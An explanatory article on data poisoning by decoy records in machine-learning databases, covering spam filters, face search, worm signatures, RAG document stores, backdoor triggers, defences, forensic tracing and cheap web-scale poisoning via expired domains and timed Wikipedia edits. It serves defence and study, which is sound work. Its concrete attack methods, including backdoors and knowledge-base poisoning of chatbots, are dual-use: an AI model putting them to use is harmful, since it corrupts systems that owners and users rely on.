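# Data Poisoning by Decoy Records in the Databases of Machine-Learning Systems

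## What decoy records are and where learned systems meet them

A decoy record is an entry that someone adds to a database so that a learned system using the database reaches a wrong conclusion. Learned systems, such as spam filters, face searches and chatbots, get their behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Adding decoys is one form of data poisoning, which means misleading a learned system by adding or changing records in the data it depends on.

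Face search is a simple example. A company copies photos from social media, stores each one with a link to the profile it came from, and sells searches. A customer submits a photo of a stranger and gets back the stored photos that the company's software rates as most similar. Suppose Ben uploads a slightly altered picture of himself to his own profile. His friends still recognize him, but the software rates the picture as similar to photos of Anna. When a customer photographs Anna in the street and runs a search, Ben's profile comes back. In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) proposed that volunteers do this on purpose, to hide people like Anna from a search they never agreed to. In the technical sense, the "attacker" is whoever adds the decoy, and may have good reasons for doing so.

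Ben's entry shows Ben and carries his name, so a clerk who checked every entry for truth would let it through.

The face-search company depends on two databases, and a decoy could go into either. The software learned to compare faces from one collection of photos, its training database. It then searches another, its reference database, each time a customer asks. (An attacker who leaves both alone and alters only the customer's photo is using a different technique, an adversarial perturbation.)

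### Into a training database

A training database holds the records from which a model learns. The model is a procedure that turns an input into an answer, and training determines the numbers inside it, called parameters.

SpamBayes, a free spam filter popular in the 2000s, is a small example of the whole path from data to prediction. Somebody collects emails, and each needs a label, the answer the model should give for it: "spam", or "ham" for legitimate mail. Training is then little more than counting. If a is the share of spam messages that contain a certain word, and b the share of ham messages that contain it, the word's raw score is a / (a + b). A score near 1 means the word appears mostly in spam. The smoothed scores are the model's parameters. When a new message arrives, the filter combines the scores of its most informative words and files the message as ham, spam or unsure.

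Suppose the database has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a certain supplier's name occurs in 20 of the ham messages and 2 of the spam. The name scores 0.09, which is safely innocent. Adding 100 spam messages that mention the supplier raises the score to 0.83. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, imagine a competitor doing this until the supplier's promotions all land in the customer's spam folder. Decoys do the most damage where honest records are few. The same 100 decoys would raise the score of a word that occurs in 500 ham messages and 20 spam only from 0.04 to 0.19.

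A neural network, the kind of model behind face search and chatbots, can have millions of parameters or far more, and no simple formula gives their right values. Training typically starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to shrink the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. A decoy counts towards the loss like any other record, so training shifts the parameters to accommodate it. Many organisations skip the first and largest part of this work by downloading a model somebody else has trained and fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset of their own. The decoy may then be in a database the organisation has never seen.

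### Into a reference database

A reference database holds the records that a finished system searches when it answers. The face-search company collects a photo and passes it through its network, which turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers (typically 128 or 512 for faces) that works like coordinates. The designers trained the network to give photos of the same person embeddings that are close together and photos of different people embeddings that are far apart. The company stores the embedding in an index, along with the link to the profile.

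The customer's photo, called the query, goes through the same network. The software then finds the stored embeddings closest to the query's embedding, a step called nearest-neighbour search, and returns the top few, or on some services only the top one. Adding a person to such a system requires no retraining, which is a large part of its appeal, but it also means that a decoy can take effect without retraining.

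Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts a language model at the end of a similar chain. Companies use it to connect chatbots to their internal files. Software usually splits a store of documents into passages and embeds each one. When a user asks a question, the software embeds it, fetches the nearest passages and adds them to the language model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. A decoy document therefore works only if the search fetches it and its text then influences the answer.

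The field has not settled on a definition of poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as an attack on the training stage, which would exclude reference databases. Evtimov and colleagues also use the term for a database that their face search only consults. The broader usage suits a database keeper better, because the same scraped photo or web page can end up in both a training set and a reference database.

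### When a decoy starts and stops acting

Once the software has indexed a decoy in a reference database, the decoy affects the next query that lands near it. The effect stops only when the decoy is deleted from that index. Evtimov and colleagues note that untagging or hiding a photo on social media is unlikely to help once the search company has its own copy linked to the profile.

A decoy in a training database has no effect until the next training run, so the delay depends on how often the system is retrained. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), assumed an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, for instance every week. Graham-Cumming, in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), tested a filter that retrained itself on every message it received, so there was almost no delay.

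Deleting a decoy from the database after training does not change the model's parameters. A word-counting filter is easy to correct, because the keeper can subtract the decoy message from its counts. A neural network has no such counts, so the dependable remedy is to retrain it without the decoys, which is expensive for a large model and assumes the keeper has found them all. Researchers have therefore developed "machine unlearning", a family of methods that try to adjust a trained model as though it had never trained on certain records.

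These methods have done badly against poison so far. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for testing them, makes the task easier by assuming that the keeper already knows which few thousand training records carry flipped labels. Even so, two of the methods kept the model useful for ordinary inputs but left it reproducing nearly all of the flipped labels. *Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely people use the word "unlearning", cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour induced by poison, across several kinds of attack and several model designs. So a keeper who finds a decoy in a training database needs to find out when it arrived and which models have trained on the database since.

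### Honest errors and tripwires

Every large database contains mistakes, and learning algorithms tolerate many of them. Work on computer worms showed in 2006 that this tolerance does not extend to decoys.

A worm is a program that spreads itself from machine to machine. Polygraph, a research system, learned to recognise worms from network traffic. It gathered suspicious transmissions, looked for strings of bytes they shared, and turned these into a signature that a firewall could block. Its designers reported that it still worked when 80% of the "suspicious" traffic was really something else. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, found that 50% was enough to stop it from reliably producing useful signatures if the noise was deliberately designed. In their scheme, each copy of the worm sends a fake transmission along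 with the real one. The fake shares random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes the worm needs to break in. Polygraph groups similar transmissions before it writes signatures. Ordinary noise would be scattered among the groups, but each fake is grouped with its own copy of the worm, so Polygraph picks out their shared random strings, which the next copy will not contain.

The fakes were mislabelled, since they sat in the worm pile without being worms, but better labelling would not solve the problem. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song misled Polygraph with examples that were all correctly labelled. They observed that most learning methods assume examples come from an indifferent source, such as nature, or even from a helpful teacher, whereas a worm's author is a malicious teacher. In one version of the attack, the worm's author has a stock of α meaningless features and puts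 each into a copy of the worm with probability p. After the learner has collected s copies, about k = αp^s of the features have appeared in every copy, so they go into the signature. A new copy contains all k features with probability p^k, so the signature misses a share of 1 − p^k of new copies. With 400 features, p = 0.995 and 200 copies, k is about 147 and the signature misses roughly 52% of new copies. Even in a scenario that favoured the defender, a worm that Polygraph could otherwise have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable machines reached 33%.

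Every label in that training database was correct. A low rate of labelling errors is therefore poor evidence that a database is free of decoys, and an algorithm's tolerance for random noise is a weak predictor of its tolerance for designed noise.

Security staff also use the word "decoy" for a tripwire, such as a fake customer account or password that exposes a thief who tries it, because no honest user has any reason to touch it. A honeypot applies the same idea to a whole computer. These decoys are meant to catch intruders, not to mislead a learned system, but they can still affect its training. Some worm-signature learners took their examples from honeypots and treated whatever arrived there as suspicious, and Perdisci and colleagues pointed out that this would let their fakes straight into the training data. A model can also learn from fake customer accounts if someone forgets to exclude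 them from a training run.

### The argument over spam filters

The issue had come up a little earlier with spam filters, under the name "Bayesian poisoning", because word-counting filters such as SpamBayes are based on Bayes's rule of probability. Graham-Cumming noticed that firms selling other kinds of filter said the poisoning worked, while the people behind Bayesian filters said it didn't.

Part of the trouble was that the name covered two practices. One was padding a spam message with innocent words to get it past the filter, which changes the query and need not touch the training database. Graham-Cumming's 2004 demonstration was mostly of this kind. Random padding got only 0.04% of messages delivered. He did better by sending one user 10,000 messages, each with a hidden remote image that signaled when the message got through, and training a second filter on the results to find words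 that worked. This method fails if the user turns off remote images.

The other practice was to plant true decoys, messages meant for the filter to learn from. Researchers at Dalhousie University tried this in 2004 by adding common English words to spam, including the spam in the training set. Graham-Cumming reports that the filter's precision, the share of messages it called spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In his own 2006 experiment, each decoy contained a single nonsense word. Each one raised the total spam count and so lowered the score of every genuine spam word. Reducing the filter's detection rate from 99.8% to just under 97% took 341,700 decoys and let through about a hundred messages. He concluded that the effect was real and that the known attacks were either impractical or easy to defeat.

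Two years later, that view looked as if it had underestimated the risk. Nelson and colleagues filled their decoys with whole dictionaries so that SpamBayes would associate ordinary words with spam and discard legitimate mail. With 101 decoys in a training set of about 10,000 messages, around 1%, the most effective of their realistic word lists led the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages, enough that most people would switch it off. The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attack added, because the decoys were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together. A narrower version targeted one particular email and needed no dictionary. An attacker who could guess 30% of the email's words and sent 300 decoys to a mailbox of 5,000 messages changed the filter's classification of that email 60% of the time.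 These decoys, too, were correctly labelled as spam.

NIST credits Perdisci's group with the first attack, in 2006, but the Dalhousie test is two years older and fits the definition. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes the early attacks as rules of thumb, each made for one application. In 2012 researchers first posed the choice of poison as a general optimisation problem. Attacks on single chosen inputs followed in 2017, along with backdoors, which make the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker picked. The survey also lists cases from outside the laboratory, involving both kinds of database. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from the users it talked to. Extremists tagged pictures of wheeled portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" so that Google's image search would return them.

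### What a keeper has to do

Anyone who keeps a database of either kind has five jobs, best done in order. The first is to describe what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker who could write the body of an email but not its header, and whose messages would always be used in training as spam. A different assumption would have led to different attacks and defences.

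Using that description, the keeper can make decoys, add them to a copy of the database, and measure how often they succeed. Testing a reference database requires indexing the decoys and running queries. Testing a training database takes more computation because it requires training the model both with and without the decoys.

Screening comes third because a keeper needs test decoys to measure how many decoys a screen lets through and how many honest records it rejects. One early screen, from the same 2008 study, rejected any message that made the filter noticeably worse when added to its training data. It caught every dictionary decoy but could not distinguish the narrower decoys from ordinary spam. Since some decoys will get past any screen, the fourth job is to limit the damage, if possible with a proof that a stated number of decoys cannot change a given answer.

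The last job is repair, which means tracing a wrong answer back to the records behind it, removing them and, for a training database, dealing with the models already trained on them. The keeper needs provenance, a record of where each entry came from and who added or changed it. Cinà and colleagues recommend keeping audit trails for this, which the keeper must have started before the decoys were added.

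## How adding records differs from altering pixels

Suppose a face search on a photo of Anna returns Ben's profile. Someone may have altered the photo or added a decoy record to either of the company's databases. The customer gets the same wrong answer in each case, but whoever maintains the databases has to look for the cause in a different place.

### Three problems in symbols

Write D for the training database, R for the reference database and x for the query. Training turns D into the model's parameters, θ = Train(D). The system's answer depends on the query, the parameters and the records it searches, so call it A(x; θ, R). (A spam filter searches nothing, so R drops out.) An attacker who wants the answer t can try any of these:

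- Perturbation: find a change δ, no larger than ε, such that A(x + δ; θ, R) = t.
- Training poisoning: find a set P of at most m records such that A(x; Train(D ∪ P), R) = t.
- Reference poisoning: find a set P of at most m records such that A(x; θ, R ∪ P) = t.

In a perturbation attack, the attacker changes only the query and leaves the databases and the model as they are. Researchers often measure this change, δ, by the largest change to any single pixel value. A common limit is ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. In training poisoning, the attacker leaves the query unchanged, adds records to the training data D, and waits for someone to retrain the model. In reference poisoning, the attacker leaves both the query and the model's parameters unchanged and adds records to the database the system searches.

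The problems also differ in difficulty. An attacker who knows the model can calculate which way to nudge each pixel, nudge it, and repeat. Training decoys are harder to design because their effect appears only after training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a two-level problem, in which each attempt to improve the decoys requires a training run, and treats many published attacks as shortcuts around it. An attacker who has a copy of the search model can test a reference decoy without a training run, by embedding it and measuring how close it lies to the query.

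Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, combine changes to the query and changes to the model in a single formula, with a limit on each. The attack is a pure perturbation when the limit on the model is zero, and pure poisoning when the limit on the query is zero. Larger changes to the query make it look less like the original, while larger changes to the model make it more likely that other people's queries go wrong too, which could give the attack away. The formula doesn't include a reference database, but adding decoys to one carries a similar risk, since a decoy can turn up in searches it was not meant for.

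| | Perturbation | Training poisoning | Reference poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The query | Some records the model trains on | Some records the system searches |
| When the attacker acts | When the query is made | Before a training run | Any time before the query |
| Queries affected | Usually just the altered one | One, a chosen group or nearly all | Those that land near a decoy |
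| How long it lasts | One query | Until someone retrains without the decoys | Until someone deletes the decoys from the index |
| What the budget counts | Size of the change, ε | Number of records, m | Number of records, m |
| What an inspector could see | At most faint noise in the query | Extra records, which may look normal | Extra records, which may look normal |

For an investigation, the most important difference is where the evidence can be found. A perturbation leaves no trace in the database because it changes only the query, whereas poisoning changes the database and may leave no trace in the query. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons a bank's training data so that the model approves the loan. The application could be entirely true, so a clerk who reread it would find no sign of the poisoning.

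### How an item is made and where it is put

Poisoning is easy to confuse with perturbation because attackers often make decoys by slightly changing an image's pixels. Poisoning means getting an item into the database, whether or not its pixels have been altered. The face-search company's network embeds both stored photos and customers' photos, so the same kind of pixel change can shift the embedding of either. Ben's altered picture is a decoy because he put it where the company would collect it. If he submitted the same file as a query, it would be an ordinary case of adversarial perturbation.

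A perturbed decoy is therefore a mixed case, with a limit ε on the change to each record and a limit m on the number of records. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used an m of 1 against a system that finds images to match a caption, with 5,000 images in its gallery. They averaged the embeddings of 100 captions, then altered an unrelated image, by at most 16/255 per pixel value, so that its embedding moved towards that average. Once in the gallery, the altered image was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while no unaltered image was the top result for more than 102. An attacker who perturbed users' queries instead of adding a record would have to alter thousands of them to get the same effect. When the queries were images instead of captions, with the same embedding model, the decoy came first for only 5.5% of them.

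Other decoys involve no altered pixels. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that fetch pairs of images and texts from a database to answer questions about photos. In its example, a user submits a photo of the White House and asks which building it is. The attacker, who wants the answer to be "Buckingham Palace", has added the same photo to the database with a text supporting that answer. The search fetches this pair because its image matches the query, and the model then relies on the text. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tests attacks built the same way.

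Liu and colleagues got the answer they wanted 98% of the time from one leading model of the day, using five such pairs per target query in a database of 481,782. They also made a perturbed version, in which the image agrees with the false text and small changes to its pixels bring it close to the query. This version succeeded slightly less often, 94% of the time, and required full knowledge of the search model, which the unaltered version did not. Its advantage is that the picture and text agree, so a human checker has less to object to. Pixel changes do not apply to text decoys, such as articles about the invented disease bixonimania.

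A perturbed item in a training database can even help the model, depending on its label. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) tested this with malicious programs modified to evade a classifier. When the training set included these programs with correct labels, the classifier got better at catching modified malware. In the heavily poisoned versions, its ability to catch them collapsed, but its F1 score, a standard summary of accuracy, stayed almost the same, so anyone monitoring only that score would have missed the problem.

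### Training on adversarial examples

For years researchers mostly studied perturbation and poisoning separately. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) connected them in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* by using perturbed images as training data. They started with the 50,000 small training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and a network already trained on them. For each image, they looked for the change of at most 8/255 per pixel value that would most increase this network's loss. The changes were small and the labels stayed the same, so a picture of a dog still looked like a dog and was still labeled "dog". They then trained networks from scratch on the altered images and tested them on ordinary ones.

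A network trained on the clean images reached 94.56% accuracy. When trained on the altered images, it reached only 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size only lowered accuracy to 90.52%. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a version of the attack that pushed each class towards a particular wrong class cut accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%.

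The networks had learned to classify the altered images almost perfectly, but the alterations contained faint patterns that networks use to recognise some other class. A dog picture altered towards "cat" contains cat patterns that people don't notice. A network that trains on many such pictures, all labelled "dog", learns to associate cat patterns with dogs, and afterwards it classifies ordinary cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling each altered image with the class that the original network assigned to it, and accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

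These figures can't be used to predict the effect of a few decoys, because the attacker altered every record. When a tenth of the images were clean, a network trained on all the images reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly better than the 82.30% it reached when trained on the clean tenth alone. The altered images were nearly useless for training, but they did not make the clean ones less useful. This suits the aim of Fowl and colleagues, who wanted to let social media companies publish users' photos in a form that outsiders could not usefully train on. In a face-recognition test, they altered only the photos of the people they wanted to protect, and the network's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

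### Why a backdoor needs a record and a trigger

A backdoor requires changing both the training database and the query. The attacker picks a trigger r, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of an image, and plants training records that contain r and have the label t. Training on these records links r to t, so the attacker can then add r to almost any query and get the answer t.

The attack needs both the poisoned training records and the checkerboard, which has no effect on a model trained without those records. A model trained on them still classifies images without the checkerboard normally, so an ordinary accuracy test will not expose the backdoor. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a checkerboard of 3 × 3 pixels on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images gave an attack success rate of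 100%. The model still classified 94.82% of ordinary images correctly.

According to the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), backdoors are the only published attacks that need control of both training and test data. Other targeted poisoning aims at one particular query and leaves it unmodified (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021, *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*). A backdoor can affect many queries, but someone has to get the trigger into each of them. Unless Anna agreed to wear the trigger, a backdoor would be of little use to the volunteers who want to hide her, because they don't control the photos that strangers take of her.

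Adding a trigger r to a query x has the same form as a perturbation, x + r, but the attacker chooses r in advance, uses the same r on every query, and need not make it faint. A sticker on a stop sign can serve as a trigger that makes a model read the sign as a speed limit.

### Why resistance to small changes does not carry over

The standard defence against perturbation is adversarial training. At each training step, the software looks for the small change to each image that would most increase the model's loss, then trains on the changed image under its original label. In symbols, it chooses θ to minimise the sum, over all records (xᵢ, yᵢ), of the largest loss that any δ within the limit ε can cause at xᵢ + δ. The resulting model tends to give the same answer for a record and for inputs very close to it.

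Adversarial training protects the neighbourhood of every record in the database, including decoys. If a decoy has a misleading label, the model learns to keep predicting that label when the pixels vary a little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, warns that a defence against poisoned training data does not necessarily protect against perturbed queries, or vice versa. For example, removing outliers from the training data may leave the model just as easy to fool with a perturbed query.

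Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, works out a case in which a wrong answer is also a stable one. The setting is kernel regression, which predicts by comparing the query with the training examples. Here the similarity of two items at distance r is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. Suppose m identical decoys with label y lie at distance r from the query and dominate that part of the data. They shift the prediction by about

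Δf = y · exp(−r²/2ℓ²) · m / (c + m),

where c reflects how strongly the training method resists fitting individual records. With m = c, the decoys have half the effect that an unlimited number would have. The slope they add at the query, meaning how fast the prediction changes as the query moves, has size r|Δf|/ℓ². At r = ℓ/10 the decoys have 99.5% of the effect they would have directly on top of the query, and as r shrinks further the slope disappears while the effect does not. A test that only checked whether small changes to the query alter the answer would find nothing unusual.

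In a reference database, the decoy about the White House contains the same image as the query, so a search model that ignored every small change to an image would retrieve it just as readily.

Experiments on backdoors have had more mixed results. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies in which models trained to resist certain perturbations became more vulnerable to backdoors. Gao and colleagues' results partly agreed. With the checkerboard trigger, adversarial training at 12/255 reduced accuracy on ordinary images to about 80% and left the attack success rate at 100%. At 16/255 the backdoor stopped working, but accuracy fell to about 70%. They got much better results from adversarial training that shifted pixels instead of changing their values, which reduced attack success to 3% with accuracy at 84%. They suggest that the shifting distorts the checkerboard.

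The result reversed when the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image. Training against pixel changes of just 4/255 reduced attack success from 98% to under 5%, while training against shifted pixels did not work well. Combining the two kinds of training worked against all the triggers tested, but average accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. So the training has to cover the kind of change the attacker uses, which a keeper seldom knows in advance.

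Text search shows a similar pattern. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested search models with reworded queries and decoy passages. The newer models, built on large language models, handled typing errors and decoys designed against them better than older models did, but still had trouble when a query used synonyms.

Adversarial training is most likely to help when the decoys are slightly altered training images. It raised the accuracy of a network trained on Fowl and colleagues' altered images to 83.01%, still well below the 94.56% reached by training on clean images. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced protective alterations designed to withstand adversarial training, so it may not keep helping even in this case.

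Adversarial training also works against feature collision, an attack on a single target query. The attacker slightly alters training images from the wrong class until the network's internal description of them resembles its description of the target. Geiping and colleagues found that adversarial training at 8/255 cut the success rate of one such attack from 100% to 5%, but also lowered accuracy from 91.97% to 77.80%. They then developed a version that trains the network on simulated decoys instead of perturbed queries. The attack succeeded in 10% of trials against this version, but accuracy was 88.64%, a trade-off many keepers would prefer.

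Zhang and colleagues note a further obstacle for search systems. A search model must respond to small differences to tell similar items apart, so it is hard to specify which differences it should learn to ignore.

### Tracing a wrong answer to the query or the database

To find out why Anna's photo returned Ben, the company can change one thing at a time. It needs a new photo of Anna and a trusted snapshot of the system from before the trouble began, including both databases and the model trained on that older data. Anna must be in the snapshot, or the older system cannot return the correct match. The company must search each reference database with its matching model, because embeddings from different models are not comparable.

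The fresh photo should be a new picture rather than a re-saved copy of the old file, because a new picture replaces every pixel value. Compressing or blurring the old file changes less, and an attacker can prepare for it. When Zhang and colleagues designed their perturbed images to survive such processing, the images still ranked first for 24.6% of queries.

The company first confirms that the original photo still returns Ben on the current system. Then it runs the fresh photo on the current system and the original photo on the snapshot.

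| Fresh photo, current system | Original photo, snapshot | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Ben | The original file is at fault: a perturbation, or just a poor photo |
| Ben | Anna | Something changed in the data or model after the snapshot: a decoy, an honest error or a bad update |
| Anna | Anna | The error needs both the original file and the current system: a backdoor trigger, or a perturbation that works only on the current model |
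| Ben | Ben | The cause is older or more general: a decoy that predates the snapshot, a weak model, or something Anna was wearing |

A final run tests the fresh photo on the snapshot as a control. In the first three cases, it should return Anna. If it doesn't, either the fresh photo or the snapshot is unreliable, and the company should repeat the test. In the last case, a correct answer from the control suggests two separate faults, one in the original file and one in the current system.

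If the trouble lies in the current system, two more searches with the fresh photo can help show whether the decoy is in the reference database or the training database. The first uses the old model to embed and search the current reference photos, and the second uses the current model to embed and search the old ones. An unaltered reference decoy should cause the error only in the first search, and a training decoy only in the second. A reference decoy with altered pixels may cause it in neither, because small pixel changes that fool one model often fail on another. When Zhang and colleagues designed decoys on substitute models, the decoys ranked first for 77% of queries on one target model and for 0.2% on another.

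None of these runs can establish intent. If an employee accidentally filed Anna's photo under Ben's name, the results would look the same as for a decoy. A fresh photo also can't rule out a physical disguise. Evtimov and colleagues mention glasses and hats that other researchers designed to fool face recognition, and these would appear in the new photo too. Neural networks vary from one training run to the next, so a borderline answer can change without any attack. Several fresh photos, and several training runs if the company can afford them, make the result more reliable.

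For a document store, the closest equivalent to a fresh photo is a reworded question, which is a weaker test. Li and colleagues found that synonyms and paraphrases can disrupt a search by themselves, so an answer that changes with the wording does not prove that anyone tampered with the original question. In any medium, the test covers only one target query, so a correct result for Anna does not rule out decoys in the database aimed at somebody else.

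## Writing down the attack model

An attack model is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Without one, a claim such as "our screen catches 95% of decoys" means little, because a screen that catches a stranger's crude decoys may miss those made by an employee who has read its source code. A good attack model fits on a page, and each line describes a condition that a tester can set.

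The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) is the nearest thing to a standard vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. Other agencies have begun to use it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), for example, maps the risks in its guidance on AI supply chains to NIST's categories. The current edition of the taxonomy dates from March 2025. NIST has since flagged an error on a page of its index of attacks, so anyone who cites the index numbers should check the correction.

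### Goal and knowledge

An attacker who wants general damage tries to cause so many wrong answers that people stop using the system, as the dictionary decoys did to SpamBayes. NIST calls this an availability breakdown. Refusal to answer is also an availability problem. For example, an attacker might plant a document saying that a chatbot is not allowed to use its search tool. NIST classifies a single wrong answer as an integrity violation, along with backdoors.

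Some goals fall in between. An attacker might want wrong answers for a whole group, such as loan applicants from one town. Vassilev and colleagues note that larger groups require more decoys.

The goal line should also include a measure of success. For general damage, the measure is accuracy on ordinary queries. For one wrong answer, it is the attack success rate on the target queries, plus a check on other queries if the attacker wants to go unnoticed. A backdoor needs one measurement with the trigger and one without. Refusals need a baseline measured without decoys, because some systems often fail to answer anyway. One question-answering system tested in *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) gave no answer to 41.4% of questions when the store contained no decoys.

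NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge as white-box (full), gray-box (partial) or black-box (little or none). A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its training settings, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries and look at the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

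"Partial" is too vague to test, so it helps to state separately whether the attacker knows the database's contents, the model, the screen and the wording of the target query. The attacker Korn describes knows nothing about how the system reasons, but is stronger than that suggests because they know the exact question, the correct answer and the wrong answer to aim for. In practice, the exact question may be the hardest of these to find out.

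### Access, budget and adaptation

The access line specifies whether the attacker can add, edit, relabel or delete records. NIST's term "training data control" covers adding and modifying records. NIST treats control of labels separately because many attackers can supply a record but not its label. NIST's definition doesn't include deletion, but a keeper should include it, since removing the honest records near a target query leaves fewer records to compete with a decoy.

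Budget means records, accounts and time. If each account can submit a limited number of records per day, then

records = accounts × records per account per day × days until someone notices.

Twenty accounts that each submit 5 records a day for two weeks can add 1,400 records. Catching the attack after one week or blocking half the accounts would halve that total. The keeper should write the total as a number and as a share of the database, and say what counts as one record, because 1% of the messages can hold far more than 1% of the words, as the spam experiments showed.

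The last line records whether the attacker can adapt to the defence. An attacker may be unaware of the screen, may know how it works, or may also see which records it rejects and try again. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box, but someone can learn about a screen from a sales brochure while knowing nothing about the model, so adaptation needs its own line. Adaptation can determine whether an attack succeeds. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, who got around 13 published defences against adversarial perturbation by designing attacks specifically for them.

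### Where NIST files attacks on a document store

NIST's definition limits poisoning to the training stage, but its taxonomy includes "knowledge base poisoning", which covers decoys in the document store of a RAG system. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a form of indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants text in a web page, email or document that a language model will later read. The attacker needs "resource control" rather than "training data control".

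There is a good case for treating this as an attack at answering time, because the decoy never changes the model and has no effect until somebody asks a question. NIST also traces many of these attacks to the fact that a language model receives its data and instructions through the same channel.

The attack can be called poisoning because the attacker plants a record in advance and can mislead everyone who asks about its subject. Korn uses the word in this sense, as does PoisonedRAG, which describes an early attack of this kind.

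The heading an attack is placed under affects which defences a keeper reads about. Under indirect prompt injection, NIST lists methods such as filtering instructions out of third-party text and helping the model separate trusted text from untrusted. These methods suit a document that contains an instruction to ignore other sources, but they do little against one that only gives a false drug dose, because there is no instruction to filter out. Checks on content and provenance, which NIST discusses under poisoning, suit that case better. The writer of an attack model can avoid the argument over headings by stating when the record enters the database and whether it acts during training or when the system answers.

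### How outsiders get records in

Many databases accept records from anyone. Around 2016, according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mislead its spam filter, which kept learning from new mail. Attackers did something similar to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Attacking a scraped database is less direct, because the attacker has to publish a page and wait for a crawler that may never collect it.

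Contractors often have more access than the public. Developers of language models pay large numbers of people to write example answers or compare answers, and any of them could supply misleading answers or comparisons. Insiders may be able to add, edit, relabel and delete records. INSS, an Israeli think tank, points out that an attacker often doesn't need to break into anything, since it may be enough to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it.

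Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get records into the database and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They considered an attacker with little skill, little money and no inside information, and found two ways that such an attacker could insert records.

The first uses expired web domains. Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from their original sites, perhaps years later. By then some site owners have let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed name can put a different image at the old address.

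At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. Across the ten datasets in the original study, the share that $1,000 would have bought ranged from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%. Older datasets tended to be more exposed. Expired domains held 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, released in 2021, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a face dataset from 2010.

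The buyer of a domain can edit its images but not their captions. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose records whose captions already named the class they wanted. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, all from domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, and then trained a model on it. Changing 0.00025% of the dataset made the model misclassify a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases.

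They also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and monitored who requested the images. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had done so. In one dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and different images, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements.

A second attack is to edit a source just before someone copies it. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on periodic snapshots, and an edit that is live at the moment of copying stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict the timing of one snapshot from the previous one, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5%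 of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

### What dataset keepers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets before publishing. Six of the datasets now come with a SHA-256 hash for each image, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Downloaders who use this option discard any image that has changed since the maintainer recorded its hash.

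Publishing hashes does not guarantee that people check them. Two of the older face datasets had included hashes for years, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes at all.

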